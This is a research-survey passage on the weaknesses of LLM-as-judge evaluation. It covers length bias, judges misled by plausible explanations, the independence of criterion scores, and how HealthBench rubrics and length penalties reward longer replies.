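Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges respond mostly to the added content in longer answers. They model an answer's perceived quality as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability includes correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They estimate it with conditional entropy, a measure of how hard the text is to predict given the question.

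To test the split, they changed each part while trying to hold the other constant. GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge. In the main experiments it was also the model under test, so a win rate of 50% there means no change from its ordinary answers.

The first experiments tested desirability. Answers that repeated GPT-4's ordinary text three times, tripling the length without adding information, won less than half of the time. So did answers full of broad, unrelated details and answers with biased, contradictory, illogical or offensive content. Answers written to be logical did better than the ordinary ones.

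Then they varied the information by asking for concise or detailed answers, with no instruction that should affect desirability. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. This fits the AlpacaEval results, where the "verbose" prompt also asked for detail. A GPT-4 judge evidently didn't reward every kind of length, since it marked down obvious repetition and digression.

A fabricated detail can add as much information mass as a fact, because information mass is measured by conditional entropy and an invented date is about as hard to predict as a real one. False details should lower desirability, but only if the judge recognizes them as false. Hu and colleagues didn't report whether the detailed answers were more correct, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the judge was right to prefer them.

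The same doubt applies to a prompt they wrote to raise both parts at once, which asks for a "richly detailed" answer that is relevant and logical throughout. The prompt raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%, and GPT-3.5's from 15% to 30%, without giving either model new knowledge. It may have led the models to include knowledge they would otherwise have left out, or it may have made their answers more appealing to GPT-4 as the judge, and win rates can't distinguish the two.

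Hu and colleagues' alternative to regression, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. In one example, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of several hundred words to a shorter baseline answer, while people preferred the shorter one. When the baseline answer was also long, GPT-4 and the people agreed. Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to evaluate the TÜLU 2 models before and after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Training raised win rates on both AdapAlpaca and ordinary AlpacaEval, but by more on AlpacaEval, so part of the apparent gain came from longer answers.

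Matching answers by length avoids the extrapolation that regression sometimes requires. However, it compares very short answers only with other very short answers, which may omit the same important points. It could therefore fail to penalize a model whose answers leave out too much.

### Newer judges

Recent studies have repeated the padding test on newer and larger sets of judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used answers from LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs that includes many attractive but wrong answers. They padded answers with the same generic text each time, so it couldn't make an answer more informative. The verbosity bias score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for four much stronger MiniMax models.

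Part of that difference may come from general unreliability. Qwen3-1.7B chose the better answer in only 46% of the pairs, worse than chance, and changed 32% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. The MiniMax models were steadier, but they still responded to text unrelated to the question.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used two tests to compare shorter and longer answers. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. In the second, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer versions contained more information.

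| What the judge responds to | Padded answer against the original | Complete answer against a cut one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length alone | Prefers the padded answer | Prefers the complete answer |
| Content alone | Declares a tie or prefers the original | Prefers the complete answer |
| Neither | No preference | Right half of the time |

The cut answers can't distinguish a judge that prefers length from one that prefers content, because both will choose the complete version. They are still a useful control. Without them, a judge that ignored the difference between the answers would appear unbiased on the padded ones.

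Five judges took both tests. The score for the padded answers is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer text minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the longer text in padded pairs | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
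| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Three of the five judges favored padded text, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter text. One summary in the paper still describes all five as preferring concise answers, but it is based on an earlier analysis that didn't separate an answer's length from whether it came first or second. The corrected results don't support it.

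The scores for GPT-4o and Claude reflect differences of only a few pairs. Claude preferred the shorter text in six more pairs than the longer one. When the prompt told the models to reason step by step before choosing, Claude's preference reversed, to +0.06, and GPT-4o's score rose to +0.26. Adding a rubric that included completeness raised Claude's score to +0.14 and GPT-4o's to +0.28. The amount of length bias therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model.

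In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and treated any choice of the longer text as a preference for length, so a judge could get a point for preferring length by choosing an unpadded original. The scores would be easier to interpret without those pairs.

Formatting mattered more than length for every judge except perhaps Llama, whose two scores were close. With the content held the same, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for text with headings, bullet points and bold type over plain prose was +0.76 on the same scale, and Claude's was +0.68. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it at least 73% of the time. One of the two people was Soumik, so the human baseline is weak. An answer broken into headed lists can look thorough without being longer,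 and correcting for length wouldn't remove that advantage.

### Near-zero correlations

A much larger study suggests that length bias has almost disappeared. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using up to 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, they found that the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that length bias has fallen sharply since 2023, but caution that they used only one set of instructions and one measure. They also switched off built-in reasoning in the models that had it.

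All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21, and the two sets of results don't fit together easily.

| Judge | Soumik: preference for the longer text | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The correlation doesn't control for content, so it can miss a bias or suggest one where none exists. If some of the longer answers were worse, the correlation could be near zero even if the judge favored length, as in the example of the 40 pairs.

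That may not be the whole explanation, because the correlations are surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction. Even if a judge's verdicts were unrelated to length, the correlation would be further from zero than 0.01 more often than not, so it is odd that all 21 are so close to zero. The judges' verdicts also matched the human ones in about 80% to 85% of the pairs without a tie, and people's preferences on this benchmark do correlate with length.

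The scores may be close to zero because the researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders. If the calculation swapped the answers but not their lengths, the results from the two orders would cancel out for every judge, whatever its preferences. Running all 21 judges on padded and cut answers would better test whether the bias has gone.

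## Can language-model judges tell when a convincing explanation is wrong?

Padding is a fairly easy test for a judge because the extra words add nothing. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer is harder to judge because it gives reasons to believe the answer, and the judge has to work out whether they are sound. Researchers can measure how well judges do this only by using explanations with known faults, so they either plant the faults themselves or choose a subject in which a program can find them.

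### Broken steps and missing steps

Mittal and Arike deliberately introduced an error into one step of each of their 450 mathematical solutions. The change could be as small as replacing "add 19x" with "subtract 19x". Their judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini.

In one task, the judges received a single step along with the steps before it and had to assess whether it followed from them. In another, they received the whole solution and had to identify the first faulty step, if there was one. The researchers repeated both tasks with the original, sound solutions to count false alarms.

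| Judge | Single step: broken ones caught | Single step: sound ones flagged | Whole solution: broken ones flagged | Whole solution: sound ones flagged | Whole solution: right step named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini judged single steps well. DeepSeek flagged more broken steps than any other judge, but it also flagged almost three in ten sound ones.

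The false alarms on whole solutions are a bigger problem. Suppose one solution in ten contains an error. Out of 100 solutions, o4-mini would flag about 9 of the 10 faulty ones and 36 of the 90 sound ones, so only about a fifth of its alarms would be correct. Some of the false alarms come from length, since a judge that wrongly objects to one step in ten has many chances to do so in a typical solution of 13 steps. The prompts may also contribute to them. For these two tasks, the prompts contain the steps of the solution but not the problem, so a sound step that uses a fact from the problem could seem unsupported.

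The judges were better at catching errors in symbols than errors in words. The broken steps that o4-mini caught had a much higher density of mathematical symbols than the ones it missed. It caught 93% of the edits that swapped a number and 81% of those that reworded a step more heavily, though there were only 37 of the latter. Most explanations outside mathematics consist of words, so judges may well do worse on them.

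Mittal and Arike then tested whether judges detect missing reasoning. They deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and had the judges score what was left on Emmons and colleagues' 0-to-4 coverage scale. GPT-4.1 also produced the reference scores, but for those it was given the complete solution and a list of the deleted steps.

| Middle steps deleted | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Reference |
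| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 | 2.17 |

With 70% of the middle steps removed, solutions still scored around 3 on average, a score meant for solutions that include most of the relevant steps. The judges were also poor at telling which solutions were missing more steps. Their scores had a rank correlation of at most 0.33 with the reference.

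The reference scores are a weak standard, because one of the judges produced them and no human checked them. Even these scores fell only to 2.17, which may be reasonable because the deletions left the beginning and end of each solution intact. The heaviest deletion removes six steps from a 13-step solution, and some of those steps may be trivial. Comparing GPT-4.1 with itself is more informative. It scored the same damaged solutions 0.78 lower on the same scale when it had access to the missing steps. All three judges date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

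### A plausible explanation for a wrong answer

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, kept each answer the same and changed only its explanation. Their benchmark, JUPE, has a main set of 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Fourteen judges saw the image, question and answer, but no reference answer, and chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

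Some explanations were plain justifications, some were the chain of thought that GPT-5.4 mini had written with its answer, and others used one of 41 persuasion techniques, including compliments and threats. The two controls were vacuous text about "carefully examining the image" that would fit any question, and a chain of thought from a different question.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
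| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Vacuous text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Chain of thought from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

A plain justification misled the judges about as much as a deliberately persuasive argument. Of the wrong answers that a judge called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, the same judge accepted 36% to 39% when a plausible explanation was added. It accepted 10% when the added text was vacuous, so random changes of verdict account for only part of the effect.

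The judges also rejected fewer right answers, which raises the possibility that they simply became more lenient. Cai and colleagues checked this with two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero and smaller percentages below it. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling wrong answers from right ones, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. With the average rates from the table, adding a plain justification moves c from −0.46 to −0.84, while d′ hardly changes (0.54 to 0.61). Cai and colleagues computed both measures for each judge separately and also found a clear shift towards acceptance, with no clear change in how well the judges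 told wrong answers from right ones.

This shift is hard to see in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two percentage points because accepting more right answers offset most of the loss from accepting more wrong ones. In a setting where most answers are wrong, the same leniency would reduce accuracy much more.

However, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation, and the researchers had set the proprietary judges to their lowest level of reasoning. Ninety-six wrong answers is also a small number. When people audited a sample, they agreed with 93% of the reference answers, so a few of the "wrong" answers may be right.

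The effect also varied a lot between judges. Open-weight models rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers when they saw an explanation, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more. Judges are somewhat harder to mislead when they know the right answer. On a separate set of easy questions, which the judges answered with 93% accuracy on their own, persuasive arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected only from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative or to solve the question first helped on average, but the instruction to be conservative raised one judge's rejection rate by 23 points and lowered another's by one.

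Results from text-only questions suggest that a strong judge can also overreact in the other direction. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge answers from Qwen3-8B, with and without the reasoning behind them. On one set of factual questions, 23% of the answers were right. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 77% of the wrong answers without seeing the reasoning and 92% after seeing it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 29% to 8%.

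Claude's accuracy rose from 76% to 84% because it became stricter and three-quarters of the answers were wrong. But it also went from rejecting 9% of the right answers to rejecting 44% of them. By the formula above, its d′ fell slightly, from about 1.9 to 1.6, so it had not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its strictness also weakened when the writing was better. Tu and colleagues found that every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers when the answers and reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model.

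Inserting true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning also made nearly all the judges more likely to call the answer incorrect. False facts had a larger effect. So the judges respond to falsehood, but they also penalize clumsy writing that doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

### True reasons that leave people stuck

An explanation can mislead without containing anything false. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit and it owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. Gemma-4-12B's explanation was that the assets were too high. That's true, but a family that reduced its assets in response would be refused again because of the home.

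Arunkumar turned seven sets of rules into programs, including those for food assistance, student aid and access to computer systems. The programs make it possible to check exactly whether an explanation for a denied request is useful. An explanation passes if changing only the facts it names, and not the request itself, could get the request allowed. If several reasons independently block the request, the explanation has to name at least one changeable fact from each.

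If any change can help, an explanation that lists every changeable fact is certain to pass this check, a weakness shared by every coverage measure. Arunkumar therefore also reports precision, the share of the named facts that belong to a real reason.

Three judges then rated explanations that 20 models had written for requests with more than one reason for denial. Each judge saw the rules, the facts of the case and the explanation. It rated from 1 to 5 whether the stated reasons were true, whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request allowed, and how good the explanation was overall.

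Arunkumar compared the ratings with the exact check using AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the neuron tests. Here it is the chance that a judge rates a passing explanation above a failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. Suppose a judge gives a 5 to 90% of the passing explanations and to 80% of the failing ones, and a 3 to the rest. The passing explanation gets the higher rating in 18% of pairs (0.9 × 0.2) and the two tie in 74%, so the AUROC is 0.18 + 0.37, or 0.55. A judge can therefore rate most good explanations highly and still be nearly useless for finding the bad ones.

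| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC: are the reasons true? | AUROC: would acting on them work? | AUROC: overall quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The wording matters so much because the question about truth has the same answer for good and bad explanations. The family's assets are above the limit, so even a perfect judge of truth would give that explanation a high mark and miss the problem. Arunkumar also had a program check whether each explanation gave a real reason, and this did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.49. For requests with only one reason for denial, where a true reason is all the applicant needs, the same check reached 0.93 on explanations from smaller models.

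To answer the question about acting on the explanation, a judge has to reapply the rules to the family with fewer assets, and then it has to consider the home. Asking the right question isn't enough, though. Qwen3.8-27B got the same prompt as the other judges but reached only 0.67, and only the exact check showed that it was the one to distrust.

An explanation's thoroughness predicted whether it passed better than its truth did. The share of the reasons it stated in full predicted passing with an AUROC of 0.73, and the number of facts it named did about as well, at 0.75. When models were prompted to name every rule behind the denial, the share of Gemma-3-12B's explanations that passed rose from 23% to 84%. Precision fell for ten of the 11 smaller models, so some of the extra facts were irrelevant. But an applicant is probably better off reading one irrelevant fact than not being told about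 the home.

The exact check relies on a language model, Qwen3-14B, to identify the facts each explanation names. Arunkumar labelled 200 explanations by hand and reached the same verdict on 95% of them. The check is also lenient, since an explanation passes if any change to the facts it names would work, even a change it doesn't suggest. When Arunkumar asked three models to tell people exactly what to change and applied the proposed changes, the advice worked only 59% to 64% of the time for explanations that had passed the check. Because the study used three judges, it can show that the question matters but not how most judges would respond to it.

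### Are a judge's separate scores really separate?

Many evaluations try to avoid vague verdicts by asking a judge for separate scores on criteria such as correctness and completeness. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores measure different things. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot queries. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

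The rank correlation between scores was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. If the judges caused this, a high score for correctness may mostly show that the judge liked the answer. Participants in the music-recommender study by Kulesza and colleagues also had trouble telling accuracy from completeness.

The five scores didn't fully explain the overall verdicts, either. Feuer and colleagues fitted regressions to predict the verdict from the scores, which left 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

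Some of this has innocent explanations. One set of models in the comparison ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that is presumably worse at everything, so even a perfect judge's scores would be highly correlated across criteria. The instructions also told judges that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, which links those two criteria. The researchers recorded a tie whenever they couldn't extract a verdict, which happened in 8% to 40% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-32B, depending on the setup. The results also come from a single benchmark and from judges that are old by now.

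Arunkumar's results suggest that a good current judge can rate two criteria independently if each is specific. GPT-6 Luna rated truth and usefulness in the same prompt, and the two ratings behaved very differently. Its rating of "overall quality" was less independent, and some of that rating's performance came from the more precise question just before it. When Luna answered one question at a time on a sample of 700 explanations, its AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while its AUROC for usefulness stayed about the same (0.96 with all the questions together, 0.97 alone).

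As with length, changing one property of an answer is more informative than looking at correlations. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, test judges with both irrelevant edits and small edits that alter what the judge is supposed to assess. Judges that scored 0.945 out of 1 for staying steady under irrelevant edits scored only 0.319 for responding to the edits that mattered. A test of consistency alone would give a high rating to a judge that always gives the same verdict.

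### What a judge can check from the page

The judges did best when the prompt contained everything they needed and asked a narrow question, either whether one step follows from the steps before it or whether a particular change would satisfy written rules. Even then, a judge has to be capable enough, and someone needs to check this by testing the judge on cases with known answers.

Judges find it harder to notice that something is missing, even when they can see the rules. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected decisions that six models had made by applying written policies, contracts and regulations. For example, a model might correctly reject a claim that the policy doesn't cover, but give a missed deadline as the reason and overlook a valid waiver. On average, 40% of the correct decisions came with justifications that were incomplete or inconsistent with the rules. The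 best of 17 existing evaluators, which included language-model judges, separated these from complete justifications with an AUROC of only 0.58. A model that the researchers trained for this task reached 0.69.

Zhao and colleagues produced their own labels in two steps. A language model extracted the claims in each response without seeing the right answer, and a program compared those claims with a list of what the justification had to contain. The labels matched human reviewers' in 84% of the cases they checked. Arunkumar's exact check divides the work in much the same way. Language models are good at reading loosely worded explanations, and this division gives them that task while supplying the standard for correctness separately, so they don't have to guess it.

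That outside evidence is hard to get for some kinds of correctness. To check whether an answer matches an image or the world, a judge needs a reference answer or a source to consult. Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires experiments on the model that produced it. Arunkumar could skip those experiments because the decisions came from written rules, which anyone can run again.

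## What do grading rubrics reward?

A rubric gives a judge narrow questions and a written standard, the two things that helped most in the tests above. The score depends on which criteria the rubric contains and how the points are added up.

HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, is a large example. Each of its 5,000 conversations ends with a message from a layperson or health professional, and the model being tested writes the reply. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that its developers compare with HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

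### From criteria to a score

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A language model reads the reply and decides, for one criterion at a time, whether the reply meets it. The score for the conversation is

score = points of all the criteria met / sum of the positive points available

Negative criteria describe faults, so a reply that meets one loses points. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from their company's medical assistant. A clinician writes that a patient with hemophilia has a joint bleed that won't stop and falling blood pressure.

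| Criterion | Points | Did the reply meet it? | Points earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement (the missing clotting protein) with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The reply scores −3 out of a possible 25 points, or −12%. If it had opened with an instruction to call the rapid response team, it would have scored 17, or 68%. That sentence is worth 20 points because the rubric adds points for including it and also deducts points for leaving it out. Negative criteria can penalize omissions, so a rubric with many negative points doesn't necessarily penalize false statements.

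The benchmark's overall score is the average of its conversation scores. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that a single conversation can have a negative score and that every conversation counts equally, however many criteria it has. Ravichandran and colleagues' own code instead raises negative scores to zero before averaging. This makes the benchmark more lenient, because once a reply's score has fallen to zero, further harm doesn't lower it.

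If all the criteria were positive, the score would measure coverage, with important items counting more. Negative criteria for specific errors add something like precision, but only for errors that a physician anticipated when writing the rubric. A statement that no criterion covers doesn't change the score, whether it is true or false.

Other designs change how much coverage a reply needs. HealthBench Professional, a later set of 525 conversations with clinicians, has 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) points out that some of these criteria combine several items, using the phrases "at least one of the following" and "all of the following". Listing every candidate can improve a reply's chances on the first kind when it is unclear which item will count. On the second kind, a reply that covers four items out of five gets no credit. *ClinConsensus*,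 which has 30 criteria per case, similarly gives no credit to a reply whose coverage of the whole rubric is below a threshold. Thin replies do worse under that scheme, but it still measures coverage.

### Why more text earns more points

Suppose a rubric has 40 positive points and a model is considering one more sentence. The sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5 points and a 2% chance of triggering a penalty of 8. It also has a 30% chance of being false in a way that no criterion mentions. The expected gain is

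0.10 × 5 − 0.02 × 8 = 0.34 points

That is 0.85% of the available points, so adding the sentence raises the score on average, even though it is three times as likely to contain an unlisted falsehood as to meet a criterion. The 30% chance of an unlisted falsehood doesn't affect the result, because the rubric deducts points only for errors it lists.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), which describes the model's safety tests, acknowledges that longer replies may be better when they add valuable information, but also have more chances to satisfy positive criteria. People can therefore use length "to artificially increase scores, without underlying improvements in usability and safety".

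OpenAI now adjusts its scores for length. It ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and estimated how much the score rose with each additional character. A reply of 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words of English, keeps its score. Longer replies lose points at a fixed rate and shorter ones gain them at the same rate:

adjusted score = score − penalty × (length − 2,000) / 500

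The penalty differs between HealthBench and its variants. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations that were especially difficult for leading models, and HealthBench Consensus uses criteria on which physicians agreed. These are the results for GPT-5.5 Instant, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Benchmark | Penalty per 500 characters | Unadjusted score | Mean length (characters) | Adjusted score |
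| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 50.9 | 1,922 | 51.4 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 21.3 | 1,794 | 22.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 40.7 | 2,775 | 38.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 94.6 | 1,919 | 94.7 |

On HealthBench Professional, the average reply was 775 characters over the reference length. The penalty is 1.47 × 775/500, or 2.3 points, which lowers the score from 40.7 to 38.4. The average length is enough for this calculation because the formula is linear. *InclusionMed* (2026), a benchmark paper from outside OpenAI, adjusts each of 4,200 grades per model before averaging them. This gives the same result as long as no individual scores are cut off at 0 or 100 before averaging.

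Adjusting for length can change comparisons between models. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 47.9 on HealthBench, below GPT-5.1 Instant's 50.8, but its replies were about 500 characters shorter. After the adjustment, both models score 49.6.

Like the AlpacaEval correction, the adjustment takes away some credit that longer answers deserve, so the result doesn't prove that the older model's advantage came from padding.

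The linear length adjustment can also be too generous to short replies. If the formula applied even to an empty reply, that reply would gain 4 × 3.92 = 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, less any penalties for omissions. GPT-5.3 Instant's unadjusted score on that benchmark was 17.8. The adjustment is probably reasonable for replies of ordinary length, but it is a poor basis for deciding how short an answer should be.

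### Why length hardly matters on HealthBench Consensus

An extra 500 characters adds only 0.20 points on HealthBench Consensus, about a fifteenth of the effect on the full benchmark. One likely reason is the type of criterion Consensus uses. It includes 3,671 conversations, and its criteria come from a list of 34. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes them as covering behaviors such as referring emergencies, responding appropriately to uncertainty and avoiding unsafe advice. A model can tell someone to call an ambulance in one sentence, and repeating that advice in a longer reply earns no more points.

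The other reason is that models already get nearly everything right. GPT-5.5 Instant was only 5.4 points short of a perfect score on Consensus, so no amount of extra text could have gained it more than that. The penalties look much more alike as a share of the points each score was missing:

| Benchmark | Points missing | Penalty per 500 characters, as a share of the missing points |
| --- | --- | --- |
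| HealthBench | 49.1 | 6.1% |
| HealthBench Hard | 78.7 | 5.0% |
| HealthBench Consensus | 5.4 | 3.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | 59.3 | 2.5% |

By this measure, Consensus is more sensitive to length than HealthBench Professional. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated the penalties from several models, not just this one. Still, it suggests that the near-perfect scores explain much of the difference. A weaker model might gain more from writing longer replies.

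A benchmark is also of little use for ranking models if they all score about 95. The four Instant models in the system card all scored between 94.5 and 95.3 before adjustment, although their average response lengths ranged from 1,717 to 2,200 characters.

Physicians sometimes disagree about whether a reply meets a "consensus" criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzes 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether a reply met one of the 34 criteria, and they disagreed in 22.5% of them. Language models do about as well as physicians at this task. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares graders by their agreement with individual physicians' labels, using an F1 measure averaged over the criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, the average physician 0.65 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.62. The grader's mistakes are therefore not the main weakness of these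 scores. Even a perfect grader would give more points to a reply that met more criteria.

### Asking the same model for a longer answer

Zhao, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length directly in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (November 2026). They used 406 open-ended clinical cases, some built around real laboratory reports. For each case, they asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for one interpretation written "concisely but completely", one with no instruction about length, and one in detail.

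DeepSeek's median reply grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,500. Scores rose with length for both models. These are the estimated gains per 1,000 characters, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Cases with a stated question | Cases built on laboratory reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.079 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.042 | 0.057 |

The average is 0.058, or 5.8 points out of 100. HealthBench's penalty comes to almost the same, 6.0 points per 1,000 characters, but this is probably a coincidence. The replies in this study were in Chinese, which conveys more meaning per character than English.

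The scoring also penalized errors more heavily than HealthBench's. Any reply that contained one of the listed safety-critical mistakes, such as altering a laboratory value, got zero for the whole case. Longer replies still scored higher, because the models rarely made those mistakes and often missed positive criteria.

Under some of those criteria, a reply can be right and still lose points. In the laboratory cases, one group of criteria required the model to state the relevant medical rule and name a source for it, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompts asked only for an interpretation. The ten models in the main study earned an average of 16.5% of the points for this, compared with 36.6% for applying the rules to the patient. Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement because a named source lets a doctor check the advice. But a model that adds more background is more likely to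 meet it, even if its conclusion is the same.

Zhao and colleagues then used the average slope to adjust all ten models' scores. The ranking on the laboratory cases didn't change. On the other cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456. They caution that this adjustment doesn't remove the influence of length. They estimated the slope from two models and applied it to ten, and on the cases with a stated question, DeepSeek gained almost twice as much per character as Qwen. A single penalty will be too harsh for some models and too lenient for others. OpenAI derived its penalties from its own models, so they may have the same problem when used to score other companies' models.

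### Writing to suit the penalty

Once developers know the length penalty, they can tailor their systems' replies to it. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a medical system that passes each question through a series of specialized steps. Its replies on HealthBench Professional averaged 4,383 characters. Its scores were highest for replies of 4,000 to 5,000 characters and lowest for replies under 2,000. Above 5,000, the penalty outweighed the additional points.

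The developers told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to "cut verbosity, never content". It had to drop filler and introductions but keep details such as doses, thresholds and warning signs. The average length fell to 2,789 characters, and the score rose from 0.617 to 0.627.

At 1.47 points per 500 characters, the length penalty would have fallen from 7.0 points to 2.3, which alone should have raised the score by 4.7 points. The reported score rose by only 1.1. If both reported scores include the penalty, as Cruz and Rey-Blanco imply, the score before the penalty fell by about 3.6 points, so the shorter replies probably lost some content that the rubrics rewarded.

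In the paper's main results, a second grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also scored the shorter replies lower, at 0.659 against 0.677, but a footnote reverses the two numbers. The gain of 1.1 points is also less than half the sampling error of about 2.3 points that Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate for the score.

The shorter replies may still be better for a busy doctor, and the penalty is partly meant to encourage them. But the higher score isn't evidence that the medical content improved.

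### Longer answers with the same score

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, August 2026) found that judges using a rubric did not reward length itself. The study used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered them at three levels of reasoning effort, and the same six configurations then graded all the answers.

Longer answers tended to score higher, but length does not fully explain the scores. For a typical question, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its score was between 0.60 and 0.74, depending on the judge. Yet Sonnet and Luna had almost identical average scores, 0.868 and 0.875, although Sonnet's answers were about 520 characters long and Luna's about 230. Luna's average also rose from 0.790 to 0.934 as its reasoning effort changed, while its answers stayed about the same length.

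An invented example shows how both results can be true. Two writers each give three answers to the same question:

| Writer | Length of answer (characters) | Score out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief | 200 | 70 |
| Brief | 230 | 80 |
| Brief | 260 | 90 |
| Wordy | 460 | 71 |
| Wordy | 520 | 81 |
| Wordy | 580 | 91 |

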